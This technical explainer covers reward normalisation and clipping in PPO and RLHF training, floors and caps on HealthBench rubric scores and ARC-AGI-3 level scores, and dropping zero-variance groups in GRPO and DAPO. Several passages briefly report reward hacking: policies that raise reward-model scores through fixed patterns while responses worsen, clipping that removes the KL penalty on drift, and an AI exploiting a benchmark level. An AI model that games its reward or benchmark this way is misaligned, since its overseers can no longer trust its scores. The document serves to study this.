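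Converting stored rewards back to raw rewards can give wrong values. Stable-Baselines3 has a function that multiplies a reward by the current σ. Applying it at the end of this run to rewards stored throughout would turn every clipped value into 10 × 20 = 200. The histogram would then show a spike at 200 that includes an early reward of 50, even though the agent may never have received a raw reward of 200.

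### What the experiments tested

Engstrom and colleagues tested the additions on simulated walking tasks, but their full ablation, in which they switched components on and off, covered only the first four on their list: clipping the value function's estimates, scaling the reward, setting the network's initial weights in a particular way, and lowering the learning rate over time. They stopped before reward clipping, which was fifth, citing limited computing resources.

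Engstrom and colleagues switched four components on and off, giving 16 configurations. They trained agents in each configuration on two tasks, Humanoid and Walker2d, over a grid of learning rates with five random seeds. For each configuration they kept the learning rate with the best average reward, which left 80 agents per task, and then compared agents trained with and without each component. Reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate each had a significant effect, and agents needed all three to reach the highest rewards in the search. This is good evidence for dividing by σ on tasks of this kind, but it isn't evidence for or against the clip that follows.

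A second comparison tested the clip only together with other additions. Standard PPO, with reward scaling, a clip at ±10 and the other additions, averaged 3,292 points on Walker2d, 2,513 on Hopper and 806 on Humanoid. A minimal PPO without the additions averaged 2,735, 2,142 and 674. Adding a similar set to TRPO, PPO's predecessor, raised its Humanoid score from 586 to 1,030. The gains ranged from 17% to 76%, but the clip could have contributed nothing to them because it wasn't tested separately.

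The tables of settings also cover a version of PPO without the ratio clip, for which Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of additions. The best settings they found included reward bounds of ±30 for Walker2d, ±10 for Humanoid and ±2.5 for Hopper. For Walker2d and Hopper, the settings also used a different scale, apparently the standard deviation of the rewards themselves instead of their running sum. On that scale, ±2.5 means 2.5 standard deviations of the reward, which is far tighter than the 71 calculated above. So PPO can get good results on at least one task with a bound that clips often, but this is weak evidence that the bound helped, because the search varied many settings together.

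An ICLR Blog Track post reviewed the question two years later and found "currently no clear evidence" that clipping after scaling helps learning. The post was written to reproduce the official code and includes no ablations of its own, so this conclusion describes the literature at the time. It also cites a large study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, which found no benefit from similarly clipping the agent's observations after normalising them, though this might help where observations vary widely.

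Sullivan and colleagues later tested a reward clip on its own in Atari, but they clipped raw game scores at −1 and 1, which changes many rewards. Their results don't show whether a clip at ±10 adds anything once rewards have been scaled. It adds nothing on tasks where no scaled reward reaches ±10.

### Normalising the score of a language model

When developers train a language model with PPO, the reward model usually gives one score R for the whole response. The training code assigns it to the last token. Every token also carries a KL penalty for drifting from the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

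penalty on a token = β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the reference)

The coefficient β sets its strength. The training reward is minus the penalty on every token, plus R on the last.

Reward models trained in the same way can produce scores in very different ranges. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used reward models of three sizes to reproduce an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts. On the validation data, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had an average score of 0.9 and a maximum of 6.0, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model had an average of 4.8 and a maximum of 11.8. Clipping at 5 would change only the very highest scores from the smaller model, but roughly half of those from the larger one. Among 2.8-billion-parameter models trained with different random seeds, the average score had a standard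 deviation of 2.4. These differences are a practical reason to normalise scores before clipping them.

OpenAI's first published code for training language models on human preferences, from 2019, normalised twice. According to ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the code first samples responses from the pre-trained model, measures the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and builds a fixed correction into the reward model so that these scores have mean 0 and variance 1. During PPO it adds the KL penalty and then "whitens" the token rewards in each minibatch, a small portion of the training batch. With m for their mean and s for their standard deviation, each reward x becomes

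(x − m) / s + m

This whitening can change a reward's sign, unlike the similar scaling in baselines, which only divides. The rewards in the blog post's example run from 1.2 to 2.0, with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.26. Whitening turns 1.2 into 0.05 and 2.0 into 3.15. With the same mean and standard deviation, it would make a reward of 1.1 negative.

Most token rewards in a response are close to zero, and whitening shifts those as well. In a minibatch of 50-token responses, each with a score of 4 on its last token and no penalties, the mean token reward is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.56. Whitening raises the last reward to 7.08 and lowers each of the others from 0 to −0.063. Each extra token now lowers the total by 0.063, so a 30-token response with the same score of 4 would total 5.26, compared with 4.00 for a 50-token response.

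Huang and colleagues trained models with and without whitening. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and the judge, GPT-3.5, preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well. The per-token penalty in the example could explain the shorter summaries, provided the code does not apply it to the padding after a summary's end, but Huang and colleagues did not test the cause.

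### Clipping the score of a language model

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of a clip on normalised scores in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese dialogue model with PPO and compared several treatments of the score. One was the scaling from baselines, which divides the score by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. Runs with and without this scaling followed similar courses, in contrast to Engstrom and colleagues' result.

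The other treatment subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and clips the result to between −δ and δ. This made training more stable than plain PPO. Runs with a larger δ changed the policy more and reached higher rewards in their second half, but Zheng and colleagues caution that higher rewards did not mean better responses in human evaluation. In their plain PPO runs, the policy learned to raise its score through fixed patterns while its responses got worse.

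Zheng and colleagues tried several bounds, including a very tight one of δ = 0.3. If normalised scores follow a normal distribution, 76% of them lie outside ±0.3, half on each side, so the clipped reward mostly indicates whether a response scored above or below average. Even in this run, the training measures showed the same upward drift, which Zheng and colleagues took as a sign that it too would collapse if it continued. A possible cause is that the bounds move with the mean score, as in Fu and colleagues' failed clip.

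Zheng and colleagues recommend a loose clip together with other constraints, above all the KL penalty. Their final recipe, PPO-max, normalises and clips each score using the history of scores, then adds the KL penalty. It trained stably for 10,000 steps. They used one model size and a subset of the data, and stopped runs once they had seen enough to compare the methods. Unlike Engstrom and colleagues in their ablation, they varied the clipping bound, but they clipped only after normalising, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the effects of the two steps. They also cite Engstrom and colleagues for a general belief that reward clipping is ineffective or even harmful in traditional reinforcement learning, but the ablation did not examine that claim.

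### The penalty before or after

Whether the KL penalty is added before or after normalisation changes how strongly it acts. PPO-max normalises and clips the score, then adds the penalty. OpenAI's 2019 code adds the penalty before whitening. *REINFORCE++* (2025), which describes a method without PPO's value function, also adds the penalty to the reward first, then normalises the resulting advantages over the whole batch.

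Write K for the response's total penalty before multiplying by β, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Normalising the score first gives

(R − μ) / σ − βK = (R − μ − βσK) / σ

When only the score R is divided by σ, the penalty's effective coefficient relative to the raw score is βσ. If β is 0.05 and σ rises from 0.5 to 2 during training, this coefficient rises from 0.025 to 0.1, so the penalty for the same drift quadruples in raw-score units. Dividing all of R − βK by σ would leave the balance between score and penalty unchanged.

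The blog post *ppo norm* (2023) argues that reward normalisation and whitening are unnecessary because a developer could get the same effect by adjusting other parameters. The formula above supports this for normalisation when σ is constant, since changing β and the overall scale would have the same effect. If σ varies, β would have to vary with it. No choice of β can reproduce clipping, because clipping treats scores above the bound differently from those below it.

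Whether the code clips before or after subtracting the penalty matters most if it works with one total per response. Suppose a response has a normalised score of 8, the ceiling is 5 and the penalty is 2. Clipping the score first gives a reward of 5 − 2 = 3, which would rise to 4 if the penalty fell to 1. Clipping the total gives min(8 − 2, 5) = 5, which would stay at 5 if the penalty fell to 1. The policy could also drift until the penalty reached 3 without losing any reward. Clipping the total therefore partly removes the penalty for the highest-scoring responses, where drift is most likely to be a sign of reward hacking.

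The order matters much less if the code clips each token's reward separately. Suppose 0.2 of the penalty falls on the last token and 1.8 on the others. Clipping after the penalty reduces the last token's reward to min(8 − 0.2, 5) = 5 and doesn't change the others, so the total is 3.2, compared with 3 when the score is clipped first.

The order also determines whether clipping produces a spike at the bound in a chart of total reward. If the code clips the total at 5, the clipped responses all land at exactly 5. If it clips the score at 5 and then subtracts penalties between 0.5 and 3, they land anywhere from 2 to 4.5, and the chart shows no spike at 5 even if the code clipped half of the scores.

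## How do capped rubric totals distort scores?

Rubric scores usually have a natural limit at the top, but penalties can take them below zero, and pipelines differ in what they do with negative scores. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health, is a good example. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. Negative points are for things a response shouldn't do, such as inventing clinical details. A judge model decides which criteria the response meets, and the usual formula is

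score = points of all criteria met / sum of the positive points

### Where the limits lie

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who asks about starting insulin and says she is scared of needles. A response can earn 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for advising her to consult her doctor about doses, for a maximum of 22. It loses 8 points for fabricated clinical information and 2 for an overly complex explanation. The example response earns all 22 points and no penalties, so it scores 22/22 = 1. If it also contained fabricated information, it would score (22 − 8)/22 = 0.64.

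If a rubric's positive points add up to P and its penalties add up to N, the numerator ranges from −N, when a response earns no points and triggers every penalty, to P, when it earns every point and triggers no penalty. Dividing by P gives a score between −N/P and 1, or between −0.45 and 1 for the insulin rubric, so an upper clip at 1 never changes a score. A response that scores exactly 1 met every positive criterion without a penalty, according to the judge. Tied scores are less common with longer rubrics, and *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that their rate on HealthBench falls as the number of criteria rises.

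A floor at 0 raises negative scores and can erase the differences between them. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar et al., 2025) describes a conversation about a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure is dropping after a joint bleed. The response earns 7 points for mentioning fluid resuscitation but misses 8 because it gives no dose for the clotting factor. It also doesn't tell the user to call for help, so it misses another 10 points and receives a separate 10-point penalty. The total is −3 out of 25, or −0.12. Without the advice on fluids, the score would have been −0.40, but a floor would turn both scores into 0.

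The resulting spike at 0 also contains responses whose scores the floor didn't change. A response to the insulin question has a raw score of 0 if it meets no criterion, or if it earns 10 points and triggers both penalties. Separating these responses from those the floor raised requires the raw scores or a flag.

How often a floor at 0 changes a score depends on the model. *Cura 1T* (2026), which describes a healthcare model, found that its base model mostly lost points on HealthBench by omitting required content, with far fewer losses from penalties. A response that only misses positive points cannot score below 0, because only penalties subtract points. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on medical data. A substantial share of the Llama 3.1 responses scored 0 or less, while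 the Qwen3 responses were concentrated between 20 and 60 on a 100-point scale. A floor on each response would therefore have raised the Llama models' scores more, though responses that scored exactly 0 would not have changed.

### Clipping each conversation or the mean

According to Inspect Evals, individual conversations can have negative scores, and only the final aggregate is clipped to between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues describe the same rule as the official protocol. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares AI models on several medical benchmarks, also clips only the mean when it scores HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark based on clinicians' queries. The pseudocode by Ravichandran and colleagues, however, clips each response's score.

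Take two conversations with scores of −0.4 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.10, which a clip on the mean leaves alone. If the pipeline clips each conversation first, the scores become 0 and 0.6 and the mean is 0.30. In general,

mean of floored scores = mean of raw scores + average shortfall below 0

where the shortfall is 0.4 for a score of −0.4 and zero for any score that isn't negative. Here the average shortfall is 0.2, which accounts for the whole difference.

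Whether the pipeline clips each conversation's score or the mean can also change which model ranks higher. A second model that scores 0.2 in both conversations has a mean of 0.2 under either rule, so it beats the first model if the pipeline clips the mean but loses if it clips each score. Flooring each score favours models whose quality varies, because good answers count in full while the harm in bad ones doesn't.

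Published results allow an estimate of this effect's size. Inspect Evals' results for HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, have standard errors of 0.017 to 0.020 on samples of 250. Multiplying by √250 gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 between conversations. The table applies a floor to normal distributions with that standard deviation, using the Hard scores that Ravichandran and colleagues list for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the means. These estimates are rough because real rubric scores aren't normally distributed.

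| Model | Mean of raw scores | Share below 0 | Mean after flooring each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 6% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.19 | 26% | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 47% | 0.13 |

The floor barely changes the strongest model's score but multiplies the weakest model's by more than six, shrinking the gap between them from 0.44 to 0.34. A benchmark with a floor on each item therefore understates progress among weak models, whose developers may be removing harmful errors before the models earn many points.

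Ravichandran and colleagues report a Hard score of 0.68 for DR. INFO, their company's clinical assistant, and compare it with published scores for other models. If their software followed the pseudocode, the two sets of scores were clipped differently. But with the same assumed spread, a floor would add well under 0.01 at a mean of 0.68, so it can't explain DR. INFO's lead of more than 0.2 over GPT-5.

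A higher score alone is also poor evidence that individual scores were floored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 on Inspect Evals' sample of Hard conversations and 0.02 in the original results. Inspect Evals clips only the mean, so the difference must have another cause, such as its use of a different judge model.

Clipping the mean also loses information, but only for very weak models, since averages of −0.05 and −0.30 would both appear as 0. The example code in Inspect Evals' documentation calculates the standard error from the averages before clipping, so it would still describe the spread around the negative value.

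### Turning penalties into credits

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid negative scores by giving credit for every penalty that a response doesn't trigger. A criterion worth −8 becomes one worth 8 points for leaving out the fabrication, and the denominator grows from P to P + N. If s is the usual score, the response's points minus its penalties equal sP, and the new score is

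new score = (sP + N) / (P + N)

Rescaling maps the lowest possible score, −N/P, to 0 and leaves 1 unchanged. No clipping is needed, and every difference between two responses to the same prompt remains, multiplied by P / (P + N). But a score of 0 becomes N / (P + N). Under the insulin rubric, a response that earns no points and triggers no penalties scores 10/32 ≈ 0.31.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench with both the usual formula and the new one. Training raised its score from 0.212 to 0.308 with the usual formula and from 0.474 to 0.539 with the new one. The new formula gives much higher scores but a smaller gain, 0.065 instead of 0.096. The new scores are close to what the usual scores would convert to on a rubric with half as many negative points as positive ones, where a usual score of 0 becomes 0.33.

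The training checkpoints ranked in the same order under both formulas, but the order of models can change. The new formula gives credit for absent penalties, which shrinks score differences in conversations with many possible penalties. Suppose one conversation has no possible penalties, and in another the possible penalties equal the possible positive points (N = P). Under the usual formula, model A scores 0.5 on both conversations, while model B scores 0.3 on the first and 0.8 on the second, so B has the higher mean, 0.55 to 0.50. The new formula leaves the first conversation's scores unchanged and raises the second's to 0.75 for A and 0.9 for B. A then has the higher mean, 0.625 to 0.600.

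*MetaRubric* (2026) also describes penalties as requirements to fulfil, but subtracts the credit a response would get just because the bad behaviour is absent. In the insulin example, this subtracts 10 points from both the numerator and the denominator, which restores the usual ratio and its zero point. Scores can then be negative again, and the method clips them.

### Adjusting for length before clipping

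Long responses tend to satisfy more criteria. In the training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the average HealthBench response grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters as the score rose. HealthBench Professional corrects for this with a length adjustment, which *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) writes as

adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)

Length is in characters, and c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional. The report uses a larger c, 0.0000784, for HealthBench Hard. A 6,000-character response loses 0.118 on Professional and 0.314 on Hard. Short responses gain points, so scores can exceed 1. A 1,000-character response with full marks gets 1.029 on Professional, and clipping each response's score at 1 would remove the extra 0.029.

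InclusionMed applies the adjustment to each response, averages the 4,200 grades for each model (eight runs on each of 525 cases), and clips only the final mean. Swapping the adjustment and the averaging would make no difference, because subtracting a multiple of the average length from the average score gives the same result. Moving the clip does matter. Suppose one response scores −0.20 with 6,000 characters and another scores 0.60 with 2,000. With the Professional adjustment, the possible orders give:

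| Order of steps | First response | Second response | Final mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust, average, clip the mean | −0.318 | 0.600 | 0.141 |
| Clip each, adjust, average | −0.118 | 0.600 | 0.241 |
| Adjust, clip each, average | 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 |

In the last row, the first response's length doesn't lower its final score, because its score was already below the floor. In the middle row, length does lower the final score, but responses that the floor raised to 0 then move to different values depending on their length, so a histogram of the adjusted scores has no clear spike.

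The length adjustment can matter more than the clip. KMed-31B scored 25.25 on Hard after adjustment, compared with 41.21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical report infers average response lengths of about 4,100 and 1,700 characters from the size of the adjustments. Without the adjustments, the scores are roughly 41.7 and 38.9, which puts KMed-31B slightly ahead. This inference is valid only if no clip acted on individual responses, because a clip could make the adjustment lower some scores by less than the formula specifies.

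### When the total is the training reward

Developers also use rubric totals as rewards. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains models with the usual ratio and no floor in the formula, so serious errors can make the reward negative. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models to support decisions about hospital patients, clips the same ratio to between 0 and 1 for each response and gives 0 to empty or trivially repetitive responses.

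With a floor, bad and very bad responses get the same reward, so GRPO gives them equal advantages and doesn't favor the less bad ones. A response to the insulin question that earns 5 points and triggers both penalties has a total of −5. If the model learns to explain more simply, the total rises to −3, but the reward is still 0. The reward rises only once the model also stops fabricating, which brings the total to 5.

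Flooring totals at zero can also reward risky behaviour. Suppose a model can answer a type of question boldly, scoring 0.6 half of the time and −0.4 otherwise, or cautiously, scoring 0.2 every time. Bold answers average 0.10, which is worse than the cautious 0.20, but with the floor they average 0.30. In an evaluation, this reversal only misranks models, but in training it teaches the model to answer boldly.

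In CLR-voyance, responses tied at the floor can still have different total rewards, because the pipeline adds separate rewards for format and tags. Training then favours the better formatted of two tied responses, even if its advice is more dangerous. An empty response also scores 0, so it ties with the harmful ones. Without a floor, it would beat them. That ranking may be right in medicine, but it could also teach a weak model to say very little.

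Replacing penalties with credits removes the ties without changing anything else in GRPO. P and N are constant for a given prompt, so the new reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of the usual ratio without a floor. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which cancels the constant, and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the multiple, so both rewards give the same advantages. Mahmoud and colleagues trained with this reward formula, but their training rubrics had only positive weights, so the experiment did not test how the formula handles penalties.

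In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, about 90% of the weight rewarded responses for containing something, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training against the stronger of two judges, the medical model gained 1.07 points on a seven-point scale for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, according to judges who didn't see the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between these changes and the rubrics' balance as a correlation. A floor on the total score would make the imbalance worse because it cancels part of the penalties a rubric contains.

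Other reward designs keep errors distinct from omissions. *ConRub-Med* (2026) scores each criterion 1 if the response gets it right, 0 if it leaves it out and −1 if it gets it wrong, then averages the scores. The average always lies between −1 and 1, so it doesn't need a floor. Some responses still tie exactly, and the method has a separate training signal for eligible ties. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) separately computes the share of positive points earned and the share of negative points triggered, each between 0 and 1.

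### A cap on each level in ARC-AGI-3

Caps at the top matter when a score has no natural maximum. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive games from ARC Prize, and its score depends on how many actions an AI needs compared with people. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains, the software measures efficiency on each level and then combines the levels of each game. Let h be the median number of actions among people who completed a level and a the number the AI used. *VISTA* (2026) writes out the official rule as

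level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

with 0 for an unfinished level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's own paper, explains the cap with a level that takes people 20 actions and an AI only 2, thanks to an exploit. The ratio of 10 would overwhelm the average for the game. The paper speaks of capping both the efficiency and the score at 1.15, which leaves some doubt about whether the cap comes before or after squaring. Capping first would allow 1.15² = 1.32. VISTA's formula puts the cap after squaring, and *OPINE-World* (2026) checked the rule against public scorecards, reproducing 1,296 level scores with the cap that applied to each card.

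The cap applies once an AI uses about 7% fewer actions than the median person, because 1/√1.15 is about 0.93. On a level that takes the median person 20 actions, an AI that uses 19 scores 1.11, and an AI scores 1.15 whether it uses 18 or 2.

A second cap limits each game's score to the weighted share of levels completed. Level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on, so the weights in a five-level game add up to 15. An AI that scores 1.15 on each of the first three levels and stops there has a weighted average of 1.15 × 6/15 = 0.46, which the second cap lowers to 0.40. Every AI that stops after level 3 with enough bonus gets exactly 0.40, so game scores can cluster at values well below 1.

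Until April 2026 the level cap was 1.00. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that players who beat the baseline by a wide margin on most levels could not reach 100% if they did poorly on just one. For example, a player who gets the maximum on four of five levels but needs 20% more actions than the baseline on level 3 scores 0.94 with the old cap. With the new cap, the bonus from the other four levels raises the weighted average to 1.06, and the second cap then limits the game score to 1.

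According to ARC Prize, the same update replaced the second-best human with the median human as the baseline, which makes it easier to score well on every level. OPINE-World left two systems out of its main comparison because their scorecards used different game versions and a different cap.

As AI systems improve, the cap discards more information. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with software that carried its reasoning over between requests, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and an average of 51.7% fewer per level. A level completed with 51.7% fewer actions would score 4.3 without the cap, but it gets the same 1.15 as a level completed with 10% fewer. VISTA therefore also reports total actions, which can differ between runs with the same score.

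## What is removed when reasoning training drops groups with identical rewards?

GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so it has no difference to learn from when all the rewards are the same. These zero-variance groups are common in training on mathematics problems, where a verifier marks each answer right or wrong and the model solves some problems every time and others never. Many pipelines drop such groups before the update, and some try to avoid sampling them. Dropping them can distort the accuracy in the training log, and researchers disagree about what else it changes.

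### Why equal rewards give no gradient

If every response in a group has reward r, the group mean is also r, and the numerator of each advantage is r − r = 0. The standard deviation in the denominator is 0 too, so implementations add a small constant δ to avoid dividing by zero:

advantage = (r − r) / (0 + δ) = 0

The training objective multiplies each token's probability ratio by this zero advantage, so the reward contributes no gradient, whether the responses were all correct or all wrong.

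Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how the update grows as the responses start to disagree. Suppose k of the G responses are correct. The advantage formula then gives each correct response √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one −√(k/(G − k)). Let d₊ be the average direction in which the model's parameters would move to make the correct responses more likely, and d₋ the same for the wrong ones. Averaging over the group gives

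update = (√(k(G − k)) / G) × (d₊ − d₋)

The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In a group of eight responses, it is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when seven are correct and 0 when all eight are correct.

This derivation covers right-or-wrong rewards and the first update after sampling. It leaves out the KL penalty, which GRPO normally includes as a separate term in the training objective. The penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so it still applies to a group with identical rewards.

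Clipping can create more groups with identical rewards by making different rewards equal. A pipeline that clips rewards before dropping these groups would discard their responses even though the reward model had ranked them.

### How often it happens

Let p be the pass rate, the probability that the current policy answers a given prompt correctly. If the G responses are independent, they are all correct with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so

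probability of a zero-variance group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

With groups of eight, this probability is 0.008 at p = 0.5, 0.43 at p = 0.9 and 0.92 at p = 0.99. The formula is symmetric, so it also gives 0.43 for a hard prompt with p = 0.1. Doubling the group to 16 reduces the probability at p = 0.9 to 0.19, but no group size helps if p is 0 or 1.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that another model, Llama-3.1-8B, had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that 44% of groups would have zero variance at G = 8, and 17% at G = 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. For about 11% of the problems, the recorded attempts were either all correct or all wrong. The formula gives these problems zero chance of producing a mixed group at any group size, although some would probably produce one with enough attempts.

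*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the share in a real run that used standard GRPO with groups of eight on MATH, a set of competition problems. Of 16,882 training steps, 9,922 (58.8%) produced zero-variance groups, which together used more than 46 million tokens. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. This fits the formula if most prompts already had pass rates above one half, because further improvement then moves those rates closer to 1.

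### Dynamic sampling in DAPO

*DAPO* uses dynamic sampling to keep zero-variance groups out of the training batch. The software draws a batch of prompts, samples 16 responses to each, and grades them with the verifier. It drops every prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and puts the rest in a buffer. If the buffer doesn't hold enough prompts for a training batch, the software draws more prompts and repeats the process with the same policy. Once the buffer is full, the software computes the advantages and updates the model.

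The training batch therefore always has the same number of mixed groups, but the number of responses needed to fill it varies. If a share z of all groups has zero variance, a full batch takes about 1 / (1 − z) times as many responses as it would without the filter. For Big-Math's 44%, the factor is about 1.8.

*DAPO* reports scores as changes are added to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling comes last and brings the largest single gain, raising the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The earlier changes included a looser ratio clip and a different treatment of long responses, so dynamic sampling might have added more or less to plain GRPO, which scored 30. Each score averages 32 passes over the test, which reduces evaluation noise but doesn't show how much the score would vary between training runs.

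*Follow the Mixed Groups*, an October 2026 preprint by Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, added dynamic sampling to plain GRPO. This raised average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks and three training runs from 45.2% to 46.2% for one model and from 57.2% to 57.8% for another, while sampling about 1.6 times as many responses. In a third experiment, on questions that a model answers by searching Wikipedia, the gain was 0.8 points, with 1.71 times as many searches and page reads. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion in *DAPO*, so the results don't contradict *DAPO*'s larger gain, but they suggest that the size of the gain depends on the setting.

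### What the filter does to the training log

Training software often reports accuracy as the share of correct responses in the batch. If it calculates this after the filter, the figure covers only the mixed groups. For prompts with pass rate p, its expected value is

pass rate among kept groups = (p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

The numerator subtracts the correct answers in the all-correct groups, and the denominator is the share of groups that remain. At p = 0.9 and G = 8 this gives (0.9 − 0.43) / 0.57 = 0.82. Other pass rates give these results:

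| True pass rate | Share of groups dropped (G = 8) | Pass rate among kept groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 6% | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 43% | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 0.87 |

The filter raises the logged figure when it would otherwise be low and lowers it when it would otherwise be high. With groups of eight, the figure can't exceed 0.875, because every kept group has at least one wrong answer. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 is logged as an improvement from 0.82 to 0.87.

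The distortion can be much larger when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 0.5 on every prompt and training raises half of the prompts to 0.99. True accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.745. But the filter removes almost all groups from the improved prompts, so logged accuracy rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. Someone relying on the logged accuracy might stop the run for lack of progress.

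The filter also truncates the distribution of group pass rates by removing the values 0 and 1. At p = 0.9, before filtering, 43% of groups have eight correct responses, 38% have seven and 15% have six. Of the groups that remain after filtering, 67% have seven correct responses and 26% have six. Someone who didn't know about the filter could see that no pass rate exceeds 7/8 and wrongly conclude that the model always makes at least one mistake in eight responses.

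Calculating accuracy before the filter easily avoids this bias. Logging separate counts of the dropped all-correct and all-wrong groups works equally well, because their pass rates are exactly 1 and 0. At p = 0.9, the kept groups contribute 0.57 × 0.82 = 0.47 and the all-correct groups contribute 0.43, which adds up to the true pass rate of 0.90.

### Whether the update loses anything

The case for dropping zero-variance groups is that they would have added nothing to the update. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, prove a version of this for individual responses. Removing a response with zero advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and removing responses whose advantages are no larger than a threshold τ changes it by at most a constant times τ. The result holds if the code still divides by the number of responses sampled, not the number kept.

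The divisor matters for whole groups too. Suppose that 56% of groups are mixed, as Bay and Yearick calculated for Big-Math at G = 8, and that the average update from a mixed group is u. A training batch of 100 prompts then gives these expected updates:

| Treatment | Prompts sampled | Mixed groups used | Divisor | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 56 | 100 | 0.56u |
| Drop groups, keep the divisor | 100 | 56 | 100 | 0.56u |
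| Drop groups, divide by the number kept | 100 | 56 | 56 | u |
| Dynamic sampling | about 179 | 100 | 100 | u |

Dividing by the number kept makes the update 1.8 times as large without changing its direction, as a higher learning rate would. The effect may be small with AdamW, the optimiser used in *DAPO*, because AdamW divides the gradient by a running measure of its size. The larger gradient is also more likely to exceed a limit on its norm, in which case gradient clipping would cancel some of the increase.

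Dynamic sampling has the same expected update but is less noisy because it averages over 100 mixed groups instead of 56. *DAPO* gives this lower noise as a main reason for the method, since the number of useful prompts per batch otherwise falls as the model improves. But plain GRPO would get almost the same update by sampling 179 prompts and using a higher learning rate. Dynamic sampling can therefore be seen as a way of enlarging the batch as zero-variance groups become more common. It doesn't change the relative weight of easy and hard prompts in the expected update, because the groups it discards already had no weight.

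A test by Duncun and colleagues suggests that sampling a larger batch doesn't always help much. For each update, they sampled 256 prompts at random and trained on 128, choosing groups with mixed rewards first. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 45.4%, compared with 45.2% for ordinary GRPO.

If the filter drops individual responses, the divisor can change the groups' relative weights. Suppose two groups have eight responses each, and the filter removes four with near-zero advantages from one group and none from the other. If the code divides each group's sum by the number of responses kept, the update from the group that lost four doubles relative to the other group's. A different learning rate cannot correct this because the factor varies from group to group.

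Some dropped groups do have a gradient. When training includes a KL penalty, dropping a group also removes the penalty's gradient on that prompt. *DAPO* has no KL penalty, but its filter can discard a reward gradient because it counts only correct answers, while the reward also penalizes very long responses. If all 16 answers in a group are correct and one is very long, the rewards differ and the advantages are nonzero, but the filter still drops the group according to the paper's formula.

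### Wasted sampling and unused information

Even if dropping these groups removes nothing from the update, the pipeline has already used compute to generate their responses. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 artificial prompts, dynamic sampling raised pass rates on the hardest prompts faster than plain GRPO did, but it sampled 3.5 times as many groups. Each prompt in the simulation had its own adjustable pass rate, so unlike in a language model, learning on one prompt could not carry over to another.

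Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, measured the cost in real training and tried to avoid it. Their method, DEPO, trains a small language model alongside the policy to predict each prompt's pass rate from its text. After 100 steps without filtering, DEPO skips every prompt with a predicted pass rate below 0.2 or above 0.8, before the policy generates any responses. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps with each method:

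| Method | Average on five mathematics benchmarks | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| DAPO with DEPO's filter instead of dynamic sampling | 40.3% | 530 |

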